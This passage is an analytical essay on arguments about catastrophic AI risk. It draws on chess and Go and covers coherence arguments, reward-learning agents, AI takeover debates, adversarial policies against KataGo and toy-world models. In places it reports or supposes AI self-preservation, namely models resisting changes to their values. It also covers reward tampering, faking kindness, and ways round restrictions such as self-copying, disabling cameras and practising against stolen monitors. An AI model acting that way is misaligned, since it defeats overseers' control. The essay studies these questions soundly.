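Shah's point is correct, and his critics have mostly tried to add what is missing. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls his argument technically sound but considers the length of the program needed to predict a system's behaviour. The twitching robot's utility function is only a list of its twitches, so including it doesn't shorten the program. But saying that Stockfish tries to win takes a few words and helps to predict an enormous number of moves. This is a reasonable way to recognise a goal, but it gives no reason to expect that advanced AI will have one.

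Katja Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that an agent that already has rough goals has a motive to make them more consistent, because it loses by its own standards whenever its choices conflict. In doing so, it will probably become more goal-directed. The strength of this pressure is uncertain, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* allows that it may be weak.

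An agent can also avoid the pump without becoming a utility maximiser. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that money-pump arguments, unlike the theorem, depend on substantive assumptions that may well be false. Suppose an agent can't rank a win at chess against a win at Go, even when one of them comes with an extra cent. It might trade a chess win plus a cent for a Go win, and then trade the Go win for a chess win without the cent. But it can avoid this loss by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. Such an agent breaks the first of the four conditions without losing money.

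A better reason to expect coherence comes from training. If developers reward a system for the outcomes it achieves, it will score poorly if it keeps returning to where it started. Such training encourages preferences about outcomes, which Shah's objection says the theorem leaves out. Coherence then depends on how people train a system and how well the training works, which experiments can investigate.

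### Consistent preferences and inconsistent errors

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' preferences fit a utility function. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes and asked models which of two they preferred, repeating the questions and swapping the order of the options. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

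*P* = Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))]

where Φ converts a score on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, a language model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

The utility functions fit better as models grew larger and more capable. One test looked for circular preferences among three outcomes, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing by coin toss would produce a circle a quarter of the time, but in the largest models the probability was below 1%. When the researchers asked questions without fixed options, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their own values, which somewhat resembles the chess robot's refusal to take up checkers.

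Other researchers doubt that such answers reveal stable preferences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined how well surveys measure language models' cultural values. They found that the answers varied a good deal with the format of the question, and that minor changes in method could alter the result. A forced choice also leaves no option for indifference. And consistent answers to a questionnaire may reflect consistent opinions in the training text but have little influence on how the model carries out tasks.

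Even taken at face value, the results aren't evidence that a model has a single simple goal. A model that assigns consistent utilities to 500 outcomes might value hundreds of different things. Coherence would let it weigh them on one scale, as Yudkowsky and Soares assume, but human welfare could be one of them. The chess robot is also coherent, and it is dangerous because it values only chess.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele and colleagues, is about mistakes. The researchers gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into bias, which is the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which is not. Suppose the right answer to a question is B. A model that answers C every time has only bias, while the errors of one that scatters its answers among A, C and D come largely from variance. The researchers define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from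 variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

They measured this on science questions, programming tasks, safety questionnaires and other tests. In all the tasks and leading models they tested, errors became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often at least as incoherent as smaller models. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the best value of a function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

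Incoherence is measured as variance's share of total error, however, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, total error drops from 0.40 to 0.10, but incoherence rises from 25% to 50%. In many of the tasks, the model's goal is also to give the right answer, so its mistakes are little evidence of how it would act with a different goal. The results are better evidence about persistence. The chess robot has to follow a long plan through many setbacks, whereas current models' errors become more erratic on long tasks, and agents running a simulated business in the test Vending-Bench sometimes lost track of the task altogether. This is somewhat reassuring about models that fail at long tasks, but less so about later models that can complete them.

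The two sets of findings are compatible, since a person can have settled preferences and still make careless mistakes in a long exam. Together, the findings suggest a system that has many fairly consistent preferences but acts on them unreliably, unlike the chess robot, which pursues one goal reliably.

### Agents that learn mainly from reward

These experiments were mostly on language models, but Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of agents that learn from reward, expects the most powerful AI to be something else. Byrnes wrote *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) in response to a book chapter by David Silver, one of AlphaZero's creators, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from reward. Silver and Sutton predict that new agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. Byrnes agrees and thinks such agents would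 lack the feature that makes today's language models fairly benign.

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text and then produces what it predicts, so observing human behaviour leads directly to imitating it. An agent that learns from reward doesn't automatically imitate what it observes. Byrnes imagines such an agent watching a man queue for ice cream. It learns that people who queue get ice cream, but it will join the queue only if it already wants some. It could also learn how kindness works by watching kind people, and even how to fake it, without becoming kind. He thinks most people are different because they have innate social drives that make fitting in and caring for others rewarding in themselves. Nobody yet knows how to write these drives into a reward function.

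Silver and Sutton suggest building rewards out of measurements and adjusting them to the user's wishes. If a user asks for help with fitness, for example, the agent's reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Byrnes objects that a powerful agent could get more reward by forcing the user to exercise for ever, or by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker. An agent given five years to improve someone's Spanish exam results could copy itself and have the copies earn or steal money, in case it needed to pay for tutors or bribes. Omohundro's chess robot robs banks for a similar reason, because money could help it achieve its goal.

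In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver discusses the paperclip story and suggests that a system which responds to people's distress would change course once it made too many paperclips, though he says much research remains to be done. Byrnes answers that if signs of distress lower the reward, the agent can gain by suppressing the signs. He accepts that a reward limited to the next hour might remove the motive for seizing power. But it would also remove the long-term planning that is supposed to make these agents valuable, so developers would have a strong reason not to use it.

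None of this requires the agent to want reward itself. An agent of the kind Byrnes studies chooses plans using a learned estimate of how good they are, and that estimate can differ from the reward. Many people avoid an addictive drug that they would find rewarding, and some take medicine to block its effects. To a reward designer, taking the medicine amounts to an agent editing its own reward function. Because the estimate and the reward can differ, a designer who writes a single simple reward can't be sure of getting an agent with a single simple goal. In *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), Byrnes adds that designers must write reward functions in code, whereas they can explain what they want to a language model in ordinary words.

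The comparison with humans weakens Byrnes's case somewhat. On his own account people learn from reward, yet most have many aims and are not ruthless. He would say this is because evolution gave them a reward function with many parts, including social ones. That seems right, but it means the danger comes from rewarding too few things or the wrong ones, and that learning from reward doesn't by itself produce a single-minded machine.

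In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that an AI can accomplish impressive things either by imitating skilled people or by searching for actions that lead to a preferred outcome. He doubts that imitation can lead far beyond what people already know. To test this, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and asks whether they would develop new sciences, as humanity did. He concludes that to reach artificial superintelligence (ASI), developers would have to replace language models or change them to rely on search, and he expects ruthlessness by default in either case.

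AI has already gone beyond its training text in at least one field. Heylighen, who does not believe in superintelligence, acknowledges its impressive recent results in proving and disproving mathematical conjectures. These results count against the view that systems built on language models will remain very limited. They are less clearly evidence against Byrnes, because a computer can check a proof, which lets developers reward a model for finding a correct one. This progress may therefore come from the change he warns about.

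A commenter on the 2026 post suggested that a language model with enough reward training might learn to pursue outcomes while keeping the human-like goals it started with. Byrnes replied that if the model learned independently for long enough, the influence of the original text would fade until nearly everything came from whatever process selected the new ideas. Neither could say how much reward training that would take. In 2025, Byrnes had written that language models with more of this training were already showing small but increasing amounts of sociopathic behaviour.

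## The objection that skill at games does not carry over to the world

Many critics doubt that a machine's superiority at a board game implies superiority anywhere else. Their doubt matters because a machine that pursues one aim ruthlessly is dangerous only if it can get its way when people oppose it. In the shutdown arithmetic, the robot went for its switch only when it was likely enough to succeed. Chess can make success seem likely, because people can no longer compete with machines at the game. Stockfish's developers report that their program is stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware.

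### What a board game leaves out

Chess is unusually convenient for a machine. The rules are fixed, and both players know them and can see the whole position. The two sides begin with equal forces, and nobody disputes the result. A computer can play out any line of moves exactly, with very little computation, and then go back to the position it started from.

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. It relied on seeing the whole board and simulating moves exactly, and it could lose any number of practice games without harm. A robot that planned to take over a power station would have to guess what the guards knew. It couldn't simulate them exactly or take back a failed first attempt, and it would start with far fewer resources than its opponents.

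The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman explain in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* why being able to start again matters a great deal in training. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a series of actions, and each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. It will complete a series of 10 actions about 60% of the time, but a series of 100 only 0.6% of the time, so it rarely learns anything from a long attempt. In a game, it can return to a promising position and try something else.

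Some useful work is like chess in this respect. A computer can test software or check a proof, and the system can try again if its attempt fails. Running a company is different, because nobody can rerun ten years of its history.

Other critics point out that intelligence doesn't remove the limits set by physics. A superintelligence building a fusion reactor would still need to run experiments, though perhaps fewer than people would. Even AlphaZero rediscovered many openings that people had played for centuries. This is a useful warning against treating intelligence as magic, but it doesn't settle who would win a conflict, since AlphaZero would beat any human even though its ideas were mostly familiar.

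### Long plans in a chaotic world

Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that AI will far outperform people in many fields and that somebody may build an AI with long-term goals. They doubt that it would defeat us, because we would have AI too. People could use systems with only short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, where somebody can judge the work as soon as it is complete. (They count winning a game of chess as a short-term goal.) To take control, an AI with long-term goals would have to be much more powerful than people equipped with these systems.

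They think it probably wouldn't be, because extra intelligence is worth less the further ahead one has to plan. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one over a few days, but far enough ahead neither does better than the average for the season. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would keep the forecast useful for only about twenty days longer, since ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. A chess program doesn't have this problem, because it knows the position exactly.

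Barak and Edelman compare two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the managers could follow the reasoning and measure the result. An AI chief executive might instead propose a strategy like a queen sacrifice in chess, which makes sense only as part of an enormous tree of moves and replies. The board would have to trust the AI blindly for years. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work in a world as unpredictable as ours.

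They also cite cognitive tests from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors, although the executives earned three times as much. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the very top of the range. This is rather weak evidence about AI. The scores help to show what companies look for when they choose among people, but a superintelligence would be far outside the range of the people tested.

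A bigger difficulty is that a long-term goal doesn't always require a long plan. The chess robot's goal is to win games for years, but disabling a switch or copying itself to another computer might take it minutes. Chaos protects us from a scheme that depends on predicting politics ten years ahead, but much less from a quick break-in. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking. They answer that people could use AI to build computer systems with mathematical proofs of their security, which would also protect us from human criminals. So for short plans, their case depends mostly on how well the defences work.

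### Certain defeat and unforeseen moves

People who expect a superintelligence to win often reply that we can be sure of losing without knowing how. An amateur playing Stockfish can't predict its moves, since if he could he would play as well as it does, but he can predict that he will lose. It would therefore be a mistake to feel safe merely because nobody can describe a convincing way for an AI to defeat us.

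That is right, but the amateur is confident because Stockfish has beaten a great many players like him at chess. No machine has such a record in open conflict with humanity, so we need some other reason to believe one would win.

The usual reason for expecting skill to matter in the world is that the world offers more options than a board does. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can't beat a careful child, because the game has too few possibilities for skill to matter. Chess has enough for a program to beat every human, and the world has far more, including some that nobody has thought of. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay similarly commented that an AI needs only one strategy that gives it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no strategy does.

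A wide range of options helps both sides, however. The machine's owner can also do things no chess player can, such as calling for help or cutting the power to the building. The machine needs only one strategy that works, but it has to pick that strategy in advance from many that only look as if they would work.

### Playing without a queen

The equal start in chess is the easiest of these features to remove, and critics have used unequal starts to argue that intelligence has limits. Even a perfect player loses a hopeless position if the opponent makes no serious mistakes. Critics also estimate the effect of a handicap using Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. Suppose a program is rated about 3,500 and each missing pawn lowers its rating by 200 points. A queen is worth about nine pawns, so without one the program should play at about 1,700.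 A grandmaster rated 2,500 should then score about 99% against it.

Volunteers have since tested this with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's methods. An ordinary chess program is badly suited to the task because it assumes that its opponent will find the best replies. Every move in a hopeless position loses to those replies, so the program has little basis for preferring a move that would confuse a human. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the volunteers trained a network on games in which Leela started without a knight and played against a program that imitated strong human play. From these games, the network learned which problems people tend to get wrong.

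The resulting programs play on the website Lichess and had completed more than a million games by December 2025. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman reports on three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers both slow and fast games. Its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest offering $300 to the first titled player to beat the program over 30 consecutive games.

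| Leela starts without | Time for each player | Opponent | Leela's result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses | Marcogio9 |
| A knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | Nakamura | Won 14–2 | Kaufman |
| A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses | Leela Chess Zero |
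| A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 | Kaufman |
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Players with an average rating of 2,166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | Leela Chess Zero |
| Two knights | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Mostly young or lower-rated players | 1 win, 3 draws, 1 loss | Leela Chess Zero |
| A queen, while the opponent gives up a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | Lost 14–20 | Leela Chess Zero |
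| A queen | Bullet (under 3 minutes) | Nakamura | Drawn match | Kaufman |

Only Xiong won the prize, though several other grandmasters tried. The program had scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong titled players at a slightly faster pace.

The critics' estimate was much too low. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) estimated that giving up a pawn's worth of material in handicap games lowers a player's performance by about 70 rating points, not 200. Without its queen, Leela performed at a rating between 2,000 and 2,700, depending on how much time the players had. But the principle behind the estimate holds, since a grandmaster with an extra queen and several hours to think should win nearly every game.

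Time matters almost as much as material. Without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2,909 in blitz but only 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem, where it still played at blitz speed. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a slow match would be fair against a human rated about 2,600 if Leela gives up a knight, or about 2,400 if it gives up a rook. Even with an extra rook and 90 minutes, nobody in Jerusalem won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90% or more. Leela beat them by keeping the position complicated until they overlooked something.

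These results suggest that a clever machine could overcome a larger material disadvantage than most people would guess, especially if its opponents had to decide quickly. An owner who can think about a robot's odd behaviour for a week is much safer than one who has to react within seconds. Knowing the opponent also helped. Leela improved by training against imitation humans, and a general AI could learn a good deal about real humans from their writing.

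However, the comparison overstates the machine's advantage in one respect. Leela can lose thousands of games and start the next one with the same pieces, while its developers adjust the program in between, but a robot that fights its owner and loses may not get another chance.

### Two stones in Go

A match in July 2026 gave people more reason for confidence. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone head start against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, the head start was worth about 18 points, and KataGo had 20 seconds for each move. Shin lost the first game and won the next two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points.

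The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought a human might need a six-stone handicap. Shin, who had studied KataGo for months beforehand, said its weakness seemed to be that it was "too perfect" and took no desperate risks even when behind. Leela's handicap network learned to make it as hard as possible for a human opponent to win, so KataGo might do better after similar training.

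Three games is a small sample, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. Still, Go has far more possible positions than chess, and a fairly small head start was enough for the best human player to win. More options in a game don't necessarily let the stronger side overcome every disadvantage.

### Beating KataGo by playing badly

Shin won by playing Go very well, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a way to beat KataGo by playing badly. They trained a second program, the adversary, using AlphaZero's method, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It therefore learned to exploit that opponent instead of becoming a good player in general. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but had no access to the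 network's parameters.

The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing at the wrong time and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, surrounded the ring, and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

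The adversary used the ring attack to win 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. The adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on good home hardware. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

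KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. This soon stopped the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a later version of KataGo. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions a move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence more thoroughly, along with two others. Go should have been an easy case, because the program is far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the researchers knew which attack to expect. Further training on ring positions didn't solve the problem. A new adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move.

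For the second defence, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, nine times. The last attacker still won 42% of games at the same level of search. They also trained a new attacker with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. It won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move but only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096, so this defence did make attacks harder.

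The third defence was a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly. It lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixed design that reduced the ring attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. However, the team tested it on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had provided, and the earlier defences also did well against old attacks before failing against new ones.

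David Wu, who created KataGo, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the program now evaluates the vast majority of the troublesome positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". Rings can differ in size, in the groups inside them and in how those groups are fighting, and there are too many combinations to cover with examples. People can often grasp the idea from a few examples, but the network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups and fail for some rings.

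Knowing the rules doesn't always help either. Tseng and colleagues found another attack that exploits a rule against repeating earlier positions. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's inputs included which moves the rule forbade. A KataGo developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, suggested that the network had not learned when the rule matters because it so rarely affects the best move.

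A machine that beats people at a task can still be beaten at it. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary, so players cannot be ranked in an order where the higher one always wins. KataGo had been public since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses the adversary uses before a learning program found them. A superintelligence might have similar weaknesses, and people could perhaps find them with the help of AI, much as Barak and Edelman propose.

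Counting on this would be risky. The adversary practised against a copy of KataGo that couldn't learn from its defeats, in a game that a computer can simulate perfectly. The owners of a general AI could also run copies of it, but they couldn't rehearse a real conflict as easily, and the AI might adapt. Blind spots can also work against people who rely on AI to monitor other systems and keep out intruders, because a hostile machine that obtains a copy of the monitor can practise against it in the same way.

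## What a toy world must contain to tell us anything about catastrophe

In the dispute over whether advanced AI would cause a catastrophe, Stockfish's relentless play worries some people, and AlphaZero's lack of goals beyond the board reassures others. Some researchers think neither program can settle the question, because a board game leaves out most of what the argument for catastrophe depends on.

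In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) tried to work out what a model must contain before it can test that argument. They start from Goodhart's law, an idea from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their extreme version is the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued far enough, would end in human extinction. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

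The hypothesis doesn't specify how much optimisation is deadly, where optimisation means how hard and how skilfully a machine pursues its goal. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. The weaker claim is that every slightly wrong goal becomes deadly at some level of optimisation. The stronger is that a single level is deadly for all such goals. Suppose one goal becomes deadly at level 10, another at 1,000, another at a million, and so on without end. Then only the weaker claim is true, and if no real machine ever gets past level 100, most of these goals will never kill anyone. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that someone could therefore accept the weaker claim and still doubt that AI is very dangerous.

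We can't safely test even the weak version by experiment. If it is true, a full test would kill everyone, and gathering less direct evidence usually involves building powerful AI. This is why Kovarik and colleagues turned to models.

### A rocket and the Moon

They explain their method with an imaginary argument between Alice, who has built a rocket, and Bob, who thinks it will miss the Moon. Bob reasons that the rocket is aimed at where the Moon is now and is too slow to get there before the Moon moves. Calculating the flight accurately might require differential calculus, which perhaps nobody in their world has invented, so Alice and Bob look for a simpler model.

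If the Moon stands still in their model, the rocket will hit it, but that doesn't answer Bob, whose argument is that the Moon moves. Less obviously, the model must also include the Moon's diameter. The Moon travels about 260,000 kilometres in three days, some 75 times its width. If it travelled only a quarter of its width, Alice's rocket would still hit it.

An inaccurate model can therefore still be informative, but it has to include every feature the argument depends on. The method can only rule models out, since a model might include all these features and be misleading for some other reason.

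### What each step of the argument requires

The argument that Kovarik and colleagues examine begins with the difficulty of saying what we want. Nobody knows how to define happiness, being human or being alive in terms of physics, so any goal we write down is likely to be slightly wrong. A machine built to maximise the number of smiling humans might fill the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiles. A model can't test this step of the argument if the things people value are already labelled in it. If the agent has one action called "help" and another called "harm", for example, the modeller has assumed that the problem of defining what we want is already solved.

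Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by letting people keep correcting the machine's goal. Kovarik and colleagues think this is promising but incomplete. A machine that learns continually from people's ratings is in effect maximising their approval over the long term, and approval is another imperfect goal.

The next step in the argument is that a machine with a slightly wrong goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can modify almost anything or take it apart for resources. A toy world can model this only if the agent can do the same to almost anything in it. Gather Town, an online space for virtual conferences, is unsuitable because its many parts are inert.

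Enough of this disruption would kill us, because we depend on our bodies and our environment. People would probably object long before then, which might give the machine a reason to get rid of them early. To test this step, a model needs an outcome that represents human extinction. In a discussion of *Extinction Risks from AI*, one commenter called literal extinction an odd outcome to study, because it depends on hard questions such as whether aliens would pay to preserve human minds. Kovarik replied that he was asking which properties a model needs, and that the answer isn't sensitive to the exact outcome.

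The final step is that restrictions will fail against a sufficiently powerful machine. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a robot whose owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. It could persuade somebody outside the circle to follow its instructions, or build a second robot that has no such orders. It could damage its cameras so that it no longer sees the chalk, or simply rub the chalk out. It might also find a method that its owners never thought of. A model has to allow for at least one of these possibilities:

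- Other agents or powerful processes respond flexibly to what the agent does.
- The agent can copy itself.
- The restrictions are part of the world, so the agent can interfere with them.
- The world contains effects that the agent's designer doesn't know about.

Kovarik and colleagues remark that simple thought experiments about utility maximisers tend to put the utility function outside the universe. The shutdown arithmetic does this too, because it allows the robot to disable its switch but allows nothing to change the rule for counting its wins.

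They add a general requirement that the modeller must have designed or chosen the model mainly for its accuracy about the thing being studied, even if it isn't very accurate. The rules of chess are a good model of chess but a poor model of a war between two medieval kingdoms. Without this requirement, a modeller could get any answer by building it into the model.

They also want the model to be solvable, meaning that an outstanding team of experts should be able to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal of interest and prove that it is. Simple Markov decision processes and some kinds of poker meet this requirement, but the real world doesn't. A model that fails only this requirement can still be informative, but nobody can prove much about it.

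### Five game worlds

Kovarik and colleagues illustrate particular conditions with several games. CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game, known among AI researchers for a program that learned to go round in circles. The Sims simulates everyday life, and Diplomacy is a board game of alliances and negotiation. The table applies all the conditions to these games, to chess and to Armstrong's gridworld, where a robot pushes blocks into a hole. A "K" marks a verdict from Kovarik and colleagues. The other verdicts come from applying their conditions to the rules of each game, and some are debatable.

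| Condition | Chess | CoastRunners | The Sims | Diplomacy against people | Armstrong's gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for accuracy | Only about chess itself (K) | No | No | No | Doubtful |
| Human values are not built-in labels | No | No | No | Only if the players' enjoyment counts | No |
| Agent can dismantle almost anything | No | No | Only in part | No | No |
| Some outcome represents extinction | No | No (K) | Doubtful | No | No |
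| Some way round restrictions | Barely | To a limited degree (K) | Not through other characters (K) | Yes (K) | Yes |
| Solvable | Not so far | Unlikely | No | No | Yes |

A crash in CoastRunners might represent the death of the boat's captain, but Kovarik and colleagues don't accept this as a stand-in for extinction. Deaths in The Sims are a poor stand-in for much the same reasons. The game calculates the characters' happiness as a quantity, and Kovarik and colleagues consider the characters too inflexible to count as other agents. The other players in Diplomacy are people, who can be very flexible. They also want to have fun, which nobody can define formally and which Kovarik and colleagues accept as a human value in a similar example.

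A chess opponent also responds flexibly, but only with legal moves. The gridworld's overseer follows one fixed rule, but its camera is part of the world, so the robot can push a block in front of the camera. This makes the gridworld a reasonable model of evading a restriction. It is also the only one of the five that a person could solve completely, and it contains no people, nothing worth dismantling and no catastrophe.

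None of the five can test the whole argument. AlphaZero's harmlessness doesn't count against it, just as a stationary Moon doesn't count against Bob, and Armstrong's robot doesn't show that Bob is right. The harmlessness of chess programs is still useful to designers, because each missing condition is a possible form of protection. Cohen and colleagues tried to provide one such protection with BoMAI's sealed room.

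### Rich enough to inform, too complex to solve

The real world meets all the conditions except solvability, as would a perfect simulation of it. To show that the conditions are independent, Kovarik and colleagues describe intermediate cases, including a model of the whole Earth inside the shooting game Doom, where human players have real wishes but the scenery is inert. None is solvable either. Simple rules don't guarantee a solvable world. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few fixed rules, yet some patterns can copy themselves. Kovarik and colleagues count it among the worlds that experts could not solve.

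Each condition seems to make a model harder to analyse, so a model that meets them all may be too complex for rigorous proof. The alternative is to experiment with increasingly powerful AI, which is dangerous if the hypothesis is true. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that AI might pose a real risk of extinction that existing scientific methods cannot detect.

*Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* observes that quite a few people are sceptical of AI risk because nobody has described it rigorously. If an informative model would be too complex to solve, we would expect to have no rigorous description whether or not the danger was real, so the lack of one is little evidence either way.

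That seems right, but Kovarik and colleagues support the claim about complexity with examples and don't prove it, so somebody may yet find a model that meets every condition and is still solvable. If they are right that nobody can analyse an adequate model, people who believe in the danger can't prove their case either, and have to rely on thought experiments and judgment.

### The idealised optimiser as a third guide

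In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2022) says that thought experiments can still help with forecasting. He looks for "anchors", things similar enough to future AI systems to help us predict them. The obvious anchor is current AI, but extrapolating from it misses important changes, because larger systems often acquire abilities that smaller ones lack. Humans are another anchor, because future systems will probably learn to do things that people do well and current machines do badly. But this comparison tempts us to assume that machines will resemble us in other ways too.

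As a third anchor, Steinhardt suggests treating an AI system as a perfect optimiser and asking what it would do, as Bostrom did with paperclips. The answers often conflict with what we see in current systems and lack the intuitive appeal of comparisons with people. Steinhardt thinks this makes them valuable, because an anchor that always gave the same answers as the others would add nothing.

He also describes what this anchor leaves out. Neural networks often generalise in natural ways, they change smoothly during training, and researchers can examine their internal representations. He thinks people who focus on ideal optimisers underrate these facts and become too pessimistic. Early thought experiments also assumed a single AI far ahead of every other technology, whereas he expects many systems of varying ability. He doubts that sharply defined "goals" will correspond neatly to anything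 in a real network.

In *Anchor weights for ML*, Steinhardt weights current systems at 4, complex systems such as brains, economies and ecosystems at 3, thought experiments at 2, and humans at only 0.3. He would also accept giving thought experiments twice the weight of current systems, but considers a ratio of five to one in either direction indefensible. If a hypothesis comes from one of the top three anchors and he can't strongly rule it out after an hour's thought, he gives it at least a 30% chance of eventually gaining support from the other two.

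These numbers are personal judgments, and one commenter fairly objected that such weights mean little without a specific question. Current models are a good guide to how next year's model will answer a medical question, but a much poorer guide to what a far more capable machine would do if it could overpower its owners. Thought experiments deserve more weight on the second question, mostly because the other guides are weak there.

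Ben Garfinkel, who has examined the classic arguments closely, is more sceptical. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he finds that most of them depend on toy thought experiments and vague concepts such as "optimisation power", and he doubts that these should count as strong evidence. Steinhardt could largely agree, since he gives thought experiments less than a fifth of the total weight.

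### How a toy model explains anything

Economists have faced the same difficulty for longer. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, asks how their unrealistic models can teach us about real markets and cities. Chess was once a model of warfare, he writes, but it has become a game that refers to nothing outside itself. He worries that the same happens to economic theory when theorists study only their own models.

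One of Sugden's two main examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling told readers to scatter dimes and pennies over a grid of 64 squares, leaving some squares empty. A coin might be content if at least a third of its neighbours are of its own type. A discontented coin moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content. After enough moves, the dimes and pennies usually form sharply separate areas, even though every coin would be content in a minority. Sugden got the same result on a computer.

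The model shows that segregation can arise without strong prejudice or deliberate policy, even though no real city is like this grid. Schelling said that a very simple demonstration can sometimes discredit a claim that begins "It stands to reason that". The chess robot, used as an existence proof, likewise discredits the claim that a machine with a harmless goal must be harmless.

Sugden's other example, George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, shows how a toy model can identify a cause. Sellers know the quality of their cars, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale, and any car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its seller. At a price of $1,000, owners will sell only cars worth up to $1,000 to them. If quality is spread evenly from zero, these cars are worth $500 on average to their sellers and $750 to buyers, so nobody pays $1,000. The same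 happens at any other price, so the market collapses. But trade resumes if sellers know no more than buyers, which shows that the difference in knowledge causes the collapse in the model. The shutdown calculation allows the same kind of comparison, because its two chess robots differ only in which games they care about.

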